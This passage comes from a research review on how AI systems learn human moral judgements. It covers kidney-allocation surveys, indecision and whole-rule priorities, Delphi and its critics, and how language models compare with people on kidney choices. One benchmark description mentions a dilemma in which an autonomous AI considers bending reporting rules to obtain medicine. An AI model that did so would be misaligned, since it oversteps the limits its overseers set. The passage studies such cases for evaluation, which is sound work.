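When people could flip a coin, the small-difference model was the best of the five for more people than any other, but it was far from fitting everyone, and the margins were small. For the median participant, the small-difference model gave the test answers a typical probability of 43%, compared with 41% for the standard model and 44% for the model in which both patients are attractive. The neural network was best for 30 people, but its median figure was 32%, about the same as guessing among three answers. Twenty answers were probably too few to train it reliably.

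To apply the models to forced choices, McElfresh and colleagues assumed that an undecided person either reconsiders until they favour someone or picks at random. Oddly, many people in this group best fit a model in which they are undecided when one patient is much better. The reason may be technical. The researchers restricted each feature's weight to between −1 and 1, and both models that use score differences double the gap between the patients, so they can represent firmer preferences within those limits even if they describe indecision wrongly. The coin flips are better evidence about indecision than models fitted to the choices of people who couldn't express it.

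### Priorities that concern the whole rule

Even someone who answers every question without hesitation may want something that the questions can't capture. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities. Each priority $j$ has a weight for its importance and ranks whole decision rules by giving each rule $F$ a score $u_j(F)$. A rule specifies what to do in every case that might arise, and a person might want it to save as many lives as possible, favour family members and spread harm fairly.

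To find what a priority recommends in a single case $x$, they hold the rest of the rule fixed and compare the two possible decisions:

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x\to A}) - u_j(F_{x\to B}).$$

$F_{x\to A}$ is the rule $F$ with its decision in case $x$ changed to A. If the difference is positive, the priority favours A. A priority is inseparable if the sign of the difference depends on how the rule decides other cases.

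Suppose patients in the north and south of a region have equal need, and two kidneys become available. Either kidney could go to a northern or a southern patient. A respondent who wants kidneys to follow need gives a rule 1 point if each area gets one kidney and 0 if one area gets both:

| Second kidney goes to | Score if the first goes north | Score if the first goes south |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 1 |
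| South | 1 | 0 |

A respondent may want one kidney to go to a patient in the north and another to a patient in the south. A survey that asks only which patient should get the first kidney gives her no way to express this, because her choice depends on where the second kidney goes.

Other common demands also can't be judged from a single decision. Someone who wants to help whoever has received least needs to know what everyone has received. Someone who wants two patients treated alike if they differ only in race wants two decisions to match, and neither decision violates that demand by itself. Researchers who study committee elections have long faced a similar problem, because a voter's opinion of one candidate may depend on who else wins.

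### Priorities that disappear or mislead

Flanigan and Si assume that a respondent combines what each priority recommends under all the possible rules for the other cases, for example by averaging. In the table, half the possibilities favour the north by 1 point and half favour the south by 1 point, so they cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in every comparison, a respondent who has it answers just like someone who lacks it but has the same other priorities, except perhaps for the amount of random noise. Collecting more answers or using a better algorithm would therefore not reveal the priority.

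A rule fitted to these answers can be far from what the respondent wants. Suppose she gives 90% of the weight to equal distribution and 10% to favouring the north, where her family lives. The survey detects only her preference for the north, so the fitted rule sends both kidneys there. By her own weights, that allocation scores 0.10, while giving one kidney to each area scores 0.95.

If the possibilities don't quite cancel, the priority affects the answers but can mislead whoever interprets them. Suppose the north has 55% of the need, and the respondent's penalty for a rule is the sum of the squared gaps between each area's share of the kidneys and its share of the need. The penalty is 0.005 for one kidney each, 0.405 if both go north and 0.605 if both go south. If the second kidney is going south, sending the first north reduces the penalty by 0.60. If the second is going north, sending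 the first south reduces it by only 0.40. Sending the first kidney north is therefore better on average, so she favours the northern patient, and the same reasoning applies to the second kidney. A standard model in which she prefers northern patients would fit her answers perfectly, but it would send both kidneys north, when she wanted the north to get 55% of them.

Real respondents may not consider every conceivable rule equally. Someone who believes that the south has been losing out might consistently choose southern patients, and a standard model would represent her wish to correct the balance as a lasting preference. Another respondent might balance her choices within the survey, favouring the north in one question and the south in the next. Flanigan and Si suggest that inseparable priorities could explain some apparently inconsistent answers. Such priorities might account for part of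 the instability in answers to the repeated kidney questions, but those data don't show whether they do.

The difficulty would not arise if respondents could compare complete rules instead of single cases. The respondent could state her view at once if asked to choose between "one kidney to each area" and "both kidneys to the north". The experiment on compromise did something similar by showing what each proposal would give every group. But a rule for a real kidney programme covers far too many cases to describe in a survey question.

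The Bradley–Terry model and other score-based models avoid the problem by assumption. Flanigan and Si prove that these models are the special case of their own model in which no priority is inseparable and people can always decide. The value of a rule is then the sum of its scores in the separate cases, so always picking the higher-scoring option gives the best rule. Developers use the same comparison format to train language models, asking which of two responses to a prompt is better.

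### Conflict and indifference

A person's priorities can conflict even when every priority is separable. Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill either your mother or 1,000 strangers. Saving lives and protecting family are both powerful reasons, and you may be unable to say which should win. You may also be unable to choose whether the trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but only because you don't care which it hits.

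A score-based model keeps only the difference between the two options' scores, which could be zero in both cases. Flanigan and Si instead add up the support for each option separately. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two totals, a person is indifferent when $s_A+s_B$ is below a threshold $\tau_r$. Otherwise, they are conflicted when

$$|s_A-s_B| < \tau_\kappa\,(s_A+s_B).$$

With both thresholds at 0.25, some invented figures show how this works:

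| Whom or what to save | Support for the first | Support for the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.45 | 0.45 | Conflict |
| Sandwich or plastic bag | 0.01 | 0.01 | Indifference |
| Five strangers or one stranger | 0.45 | 0 | Saves the five |

Whether a person is indifferent or conflicted matters when designers use the answers. If the person is indifferent, a designer can follow other people's preferences and that person will lose little, but if the person is conflicted, either decision sacrifices something they care about. An even split in a model's output doesn't show which is the case.

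Flanigan and Si looked for evidence that people experience such states by searching Keswani and colleagues' 20 kidney interviews for signs of indecision, both by hand and with a language model. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, and eight did so on two or more of their three comparisons. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But the signs included hedges such as "probably" and "I guess", which many people use even when they have made up their minds, and two of the three comparisons were already known to make people waver. The interviews make it plausible that people often feel undecided about hard cases, but they don't show how often this happens in an ordinary survey.

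### What it costs to force an answer

Flanigan and Si used simulated people to measure how much indecision matters for learning. Each person had fixed weights on five features, and all their priorities were separable. A program used active learning to choose comparisons between candidates, and assumed that the person followed the Bradley–Terry model. In reality, when simulated people were undecided, they chose in one of three other ways. The researchers ran each version with 40 sets of weights and measured how much value the fitted rule lost when it chose among five candidates:

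| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is expressed as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst possible loss is the fitted rule's largest loss on any conceivable set of candidates, so it indicates little about how often large mistakes would occur.

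The fitted weights were less accurate than the small average losses suggest, with a total error between 14% and 24% of the maximum. They made people who followed their most important feature appear to care about it even more than they did, and people who picked candidates like themselves appear to value their own characteristics. These errors may be acceptable to a designer who only wants good decisions in typical cases, but publishing the weights as a statement of what people value would misreport those values.

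Flanigan and Si measure loss against the rule with the highest weighted total, but they don't claim that a conflicted person would prefer that rule. When someone is torn between two patients, there may be no right answer to compare the program's choice with.

### How many questions an "I can't decide" can save

A program can learn more from a report of indecision than from a choice. Suppose a person has two priorities whose weights add up to 1. One patient is better on the first priority, and the other is better by the same amount on the second. If she has to choose and picks the first patient, the first priority's weight is probably above 0.5. If she is allowed to report a conflict and does so, and $\tau_\kappa$ is 0.2, that weight must be between 0.4 and 0.6. Ignoring random noise, the choice rules out half the possible weights and the report rules out four-fifths.

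In simulations with both thresholds at 0.4, a program that used such reports needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. Learning from forced choices left an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Discarding every undecided answer was worse, with an error of 0.34. The discarded questions aren't a random sample, so a program that ignores them may never find the right weights.

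Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference to how fast the program learned. A survey could therefore get most of the benefit from a single "I can't decide" button, although it would not show which decisions people find painful. The program also learned nearly as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds itself. Forced choices did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything and were assumed to resolve their indecision as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

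These figures are probably optimistic for real surveys. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, and the program was given the form of the rule that produced their reports. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might press the button to save effort. They also expect smaller gains when a program doesn't choose the questions, since undecided answers may then be rarer or less informative. In McElfresh and colleagues' study, participants seemed to be undecided for different reasons. A program that treated every coin flip as a sign of evenly matched priorities would misinterpret the answers of someone who flips a coin whenever both patients seem deserving.

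### Asking people for their priorities

Letting people report indecision doesn't help with priorities that concern the whole rule, so Flanigan and Si propose asking about these directly. A program would prompt a person to describe in words how a rule should and shouldn't behave, and turn each demand into a formula. It would then collect comparisons and use them to estimate the weights. If the person mentioned a new priority when explaining an answer, the program would add it and reinterpret the earlier answers. With the formulas, it could detect that the respondent with the 55% target wants a balance between north and south, whereas a standard model detected only a preference for northern patients.

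Turning words into formulas is the hardest step. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule earns credit for each case in which it saves the larger group, or that it fails unless it does so every time. A rule that saves the larger group in 99 cases out of 100 scores 0.99 on the first reading and 0 on the second. The person may not know which they meant. Flanigan and Si doubt that people have exact scores for rules in their heads, but argue that a rough model of someone's real priorities may be more faithful than a precise model that omits those priorities. They suggest that the program track its uncertainty about the formulas and ask the person again when that uncertainty would affect a decision.

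People may also forget to mention a priority. Flanigan and Si think it reasonable to assume that people mention their most important priorities first, but they haven't tested this or any other part of the procedure on people. In the kidney interviews, some participants discovered what they thought about a feature only while explaining a choice, which supports asking for reasons as people choose. Some priorities may not fit the format either. A person who refuses on principle to trade one value against another has a different kind of commitment from someone who gives that value a large weight, but the model represents both as weights.

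The calculation can also be large. The earlier survey of eight patient profiles had 28 pairs, and there are more than 268 million ways to pick one patient from each pair. A program can sample these possibilities instead of checking them all, but no calculation can recover the weight of a priority that cancels out in every comparison. Even if the respondent with family in the north explained that she wanted an equal split, her choices between single patients would not show whether that mattered more to her than her family did. Finding that out would require asking her to compare whole allocations.

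## Delphi and its successors: learning moral verdicts from text

Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, which someone must then turn into formulas. A language model can learn from the words directly. Given a phrase such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend", it predicts the verdict people would give. Nobody has to decide beforehand which features matter, such as the caller, the hour or the reason. Nor does anyone have to translate the story into the abstract form used in the 2017 proposal by Conitzer and colleagues.

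This convenience makes the model harder to inspect. A weighted sum shows how many years of life count as much as one dependent. When a model has billions of parameters, a critic has to infer what matters by changing the input sentence and seeing whether the answer changes.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, an early data set for this approach, in 2020. It covers justice, deontology (the ethics of duties), virtue, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), a critique of such work, describes the scenarios in ETHICS as "clear cut". The data set therefore tests whether a model gives verdicts that few people would dispute, and provides little evidence of how the model handles disagreement.

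### A collection of 1.7 million verdicts

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. Their model, Delphi, takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". It can also take a moral statement and return agreement or disagreement. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports further tests and an extended system.

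They built the training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from four existing collections:

| Source | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts, labelled for offensive content | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Short common-sense scenarios | 21,000 |

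The 1.7 million examples come from a smaller number of judgements, because the researchers used templates to turn one verdict into several examples. From the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", they made a statement for Delphi to accept and a reversed one ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others") for it to reject. They also rephrased acts as questions and combined them with background details.

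The verdicts came from crowdworkers, whom Jiang and colleagues describe as mostly educated, white and American. Many of the situations came from Reddit. According to Talat and colleagues, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel supplied much or all of the material for Social Chemistry, on which Moral Stories was also built.

Delphi started as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Further training on common-sense questions turned T5 into UNICORN, a model that could draw on facts such as the danger of touching a live socket. Jiang and colleagues then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about three days. For each act, the model learned to produce a label (good, bad or a matter of personal discretion) and a short verdict in words.

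### How accurate Delphi was

Three crowdworkers rated each of Delphi's answers to 1,000 examples it had not seen in training, and the majority accepted 92.8% of the answers. The paper also describes this figure as agreement with the original labels, but the raters judged whether an answer was plausible. That may be an easier standard to meet, since a person who would call an act "rude" might also accept "it's okay".

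| Model | Answers rated correct |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 60.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip a language model to predict moral judgements. Their comparison of Delphi with GPT-3 and GPT-4 is weak evidence for this, because Delphi had trained on more than a million examples in the same format and from the same sources as the test. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 improved by over 22 percentage points and scored higher than GPT-4 did with none. Much of Delphi's lead may therefore come from practice with the expected kind of answer.

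Another result suggests that many of the test cases were easy. A smaller version of the model reached 86.9% on an automatic test after training on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank, or roughly 1,700 examples. Training on the full collection, which is a thousand times as large, raised this to 93.2%. The variety of examples also mattered. Training on a mixture that included acts with added circumstances ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7%, compared with 87.1% for a set seven times as large that described acts without circumstances.

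Delphi was good at adjusting its verdicts to circumstances. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On 259 situations of this kind that the researchers wrote, Delphi was 16.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3. When an added detail changed people's verdicts, Delphi's shifted in the same direction every time, and by a matching amount in 74.5% of cases.

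### Rewording and prejudice

A reliable model must also keep its verdict when a change makes no moral difference, and Delphi often failed to do this. In the journal paper's illustration, it appears to have rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but two paraphrases as bad. Its verdicts also varied oddly with amounts of money. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on one's children's Christmas presents "reasonable", $15,000 and $15 million "okay", and $15 billion "wasteful".

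Jiang and colleagues put Delphi online, where the public sent it more than four million queries. Visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Delphi also handled lawbreaking poorly. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, though people might excuse it in an emergency.

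To measure prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group should have every right and counted each failure to affirm one as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The failure rate was zero for identities defined by gender and sexual orientation but 6.1% for those defined by wealth or class, with poor and homeless people affected most.

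When the researchers added "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the failure rate fell to 0.2%. The original wording is ambiguous, because someone might reject it as a false description of how the world treats poor people. Some of the 105 failures may therefore reflect this reading more than bias against the group. Either way, a user who asks about a homeless person's rights gets the same answer.

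Delphi was only sometimes right about norms in other cultures. It labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people would find it offensive.

### Adding data and adding rules

Jiang and colleagues tried two repairs. For the first, they selected 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender or other identities. Annotators saw Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it wrong. Delphi+, a model trained on these corrections and the Norm Bank, failed on 0.7% of the original rights statements and 0.1% of those with "should". Because the annotators saw Delphi's answers, they may have left some doubtful verdicts uncorrected.

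The other repair, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. It collects several verdicts on each act. Some come from Delphi, which judges the original sentence, its paraphrases and its separate parts. Others come from ten rules based on Gert's *Common Morality*, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". To apply the rules, the program uses a second language model to infer what the act probably involves, then looks for words that signal killing, pain and so on.

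The program then looks for contradictions, such as different verdicts on two paraphrases. It chooses which verdicts to keep by maximizing

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the program keeps verdict $i$ and 0 if it drops it. The weight $w_i$ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the whole act or a paraphrase, and 1 for every other verdict. For each pair of contradictory verdicts, $x_{ij}$ adds a point unless the program keeps both. The program's answer is the majority vote among the verdicts it keeps.

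Suppose Delphi rates an act neutral but rates two paraphrases bad, and two of the rules also condemn it. The neutral verdict contradicts the other four. Keeping all five earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11 points. Dropping the neutral verdict loses 3 points but gains 1 for each of the four contradictions it resolves, for a total of 12, so the program drops it and the answer is "bad". With only one rule against the act, both choices would earn 10 points.

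The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the public website, but 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. The hybrid's main advantage is that a person can see which verdicts led to the answer and change a rule. However, someone has to choose the rules and weights. Jiang and colleagues say that using Gert's list doesn't mean they endorse it and that other rules could replace it.

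### Whose norms does the model learn?

Talat and colleagues object to the task of generating moral verdicts from text, however accurate the model becomes. They argue, among other things, that short descriptions leave out context that people would use, and cite an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. It is also hard to know in advance which details a case needs. The feature lists in the kidney surveys also left out context, but readers could at least see what the lists contained.

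They also argue that the labels mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi output "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise rather than immoral. It output "you shouldn't" for both a Mormon and a pregnant woman drinking coffee, although the first answer concerns religion and the second concerns health.

Talat and colleagues object mainly that a model trained this way can at best reproduce the verdicts of the people who labelled its data, at the time they labelled them. Yet it answers "it's wrong" without mentioning those people. The majority view can also change, as it did on slavery. They think that a society revises its norms through debate, and that a model gives people no way to argue back and nobody to hold responsible. They would rather make particular technologies safer, as engineers did with seat belts, than build machines that issue moral verdicts.

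Jiang and colleagues reply that their aim is descriptive. They want to model what people judge, and they publish the Norm Bank without endorsing its verdicts. They chose to learn from examples partly to avoid imposing scientists' own principles. In the preprint, they write of predicting "people's ethical judgments". In the journal version, they narrow this to the judgements of US participants, acknowledge that these participants are a limited slice of the population, and call for data from around the world. They also say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

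The journal version answers the charge that moral disagreement makes the project hopeless by citing evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that moral systems have much in common. It also defends the mixture of labels, arguing that psychologists have found no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That argument applies better to judgements about rudeness in a library than to judgements about soy allergies.

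The reply is convincing as a defence of the research. Describing what American crowdworkers think is a legitimate project, and an output such as "most of our annotators called this wrong" would do that without appearing to prescribe anything. The reply is less convincing as a defence of some uses of Delphi that the researchers demonstrate. In one, a second model writes five possible continuations of a story and Delphi's scores determine which one to keep, so the annotators' average view acts as a rule for what the program may write. Human raters found that the resulting stories had better moral implications, but readers would not know whose standards had shaped them.

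### Average verdicts and the spread around them

General-purpose language models now answer moral questions without special training on verdicts. When evaluating their answers, it is easy to confuse three achievements: matching the average verdict, predicting the distribution of verdicts, and making good moral judgements.

Suppose 80 people in 100 would give a kidney to patient A and the other 20 to patient B. A model that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. A model that picks A in 80% of its runs reproduces the split, but agrees with a randomly chosen person only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. Scoring models by their agreement with individual answers therefore favours one that never gives the minority's answer, and neither percentage shows whether A should get the kidney.

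*Who Gets the Kidney?* examines the first two achievements. It compares people's choices in earlier kidney surveys with those of nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer versions may behave differently.

On the 14 pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues' survey, most models chose the same patient as the majority of people when the patients differed only in age or drinking. They matched the majority less reliably on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, whereas most people chose those with more.

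The models also varied much less than people did. The researchers put the questions to each model 60 times and counted how often it chose the patient whom it chose less often overall:

| Who answered | Less popular choice |
|---|---|
| People | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% |

One could object that the human figure comes from many people, while each of the other figures comes from a single system. The researchers answer that a hospital would probably consult the same model repeatedly, so its answers would replace a range of human views.

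They then used the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' survey. Every model agreed with people about the two highest-ranked and the two lowest-ranked profiles, but many treated drinking as more important than age, whereas people did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the lighter drinker.

By Freedman and colleagues' fitted scores, about 40% of respondents would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily. A model that always puts drinking before age in this way agrees with a large minority, but if that one model advised every hospital, the majority's view would never prevail in these cases.

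The differences were largest in the controversial cases that Boerstler and colleagues designed to test stability. When one patient was better on every feature, over 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. When the features conflicted, most models often disagreed with the majority. They gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work, and less to waiting time. Child dependents also tended not to outweigh a serious criminal record in the models' choices. Many participants changed their own answers to these cases from day to day, so the human majority is a less stable standard for them than for the easy cases.

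### Teaching a model when to hesitate

When given the option to flip a coin, people used it across nearly all the cases, while the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but far less than people. Replacing the coin with explanations such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed how often a few models declined to choose a patient, but the rate stayed low. This matters because a firm recommendation can make a contested choice look settled.

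The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models, or trained them further on a specific task. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of adjustable parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained the models on 30 answers from each of 132 people (3,960 in all) and tested them on each person's remaining ten.

| Model | Forced choice: before | Forced choice: after | Coin allowed: before | Coin allowed: after |
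|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |
| Small neural network | – | 77% | – | 67% |

The gains are large, and the models came to treat drinking and dependents more as people do. But the best language model only equalled a decision tree, a far simpler program fitted to the same answers. When a case consists of three numbers per patient, a model's knowledge of language seems to add little. That knowledge would be more useful for cases in free text, which a decision tree cannot process. Disagreement between people may limit every program in the table, as with the network trained on Moral Machine answers.

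None of the four models expressed indecision before training. All did afterwards, so they had learned that people are sometimes undecided, but they had learned little about when. Over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. If people flip the coin 30% of the time, as in McElfresh and colleagues' first survey, 70% of the flips made by a program flipping at random would be in cases where the person had made a choice.

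Matching each person's coin flips is a harsh test, though, because a program that has no information about who is answering can at best predict what share of people will be undecided about a case. The researchers suggest training models on the distribution of human choices instead of single answers. They also warn that the surveys mostly sampled Western, educated populations, so a model could match that distribution perfectly and still misrepresent people elsewhere.

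### Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict

A model can reach a popular verdict for poor reasons, so testing how well it judges requires a different kind of test. *MOREBENCH* (2025) uses 1,000 dilemmas to evaluate the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In some, a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system acting on its own must decide, for example, whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

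For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria. Most concern whether the model identifies a relevant consideration, weighs it against others or offers practical help. Each has a weight from +3 for something essential to −3 for something seriously harmful. Reasoning that meets every desirable criterion and no harmful one scores 100, and reasoning that does the reverse scores 0.

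Suppose a case had only three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −3. If each counts in proportion to its weight, a response that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third earns six of the eight available points, or 75%. The verdict itself does not affect the score unless it amounts to illegal or harmful advice. To check that the criteria did not favour one conclusion, the researchers had two groups of experts argue for opposite answers to the same 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments received nearly the same average score.

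The tests covered models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's size and its results in mathematics, programming and science did not predict how well it did on the tests. Models also reasoned better within Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty than within other moral theories. A model's advice may therefore depend on which theory its training favoured, even when its reasoning looks thorough.

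The scoring has its own weaknesses. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether a response meets each criterion. Its agreement with human experts was as low as 76 in one category, on a measure where 100 is perfect. Developers of closed models also tend to release only summaries of the models' reasoning, so the test may miss considerations that influenced the answer. About 72% of the experts who wrote the criteria were from the United States or Britain, and people elsewhere might want to include considerations that these experts left out.
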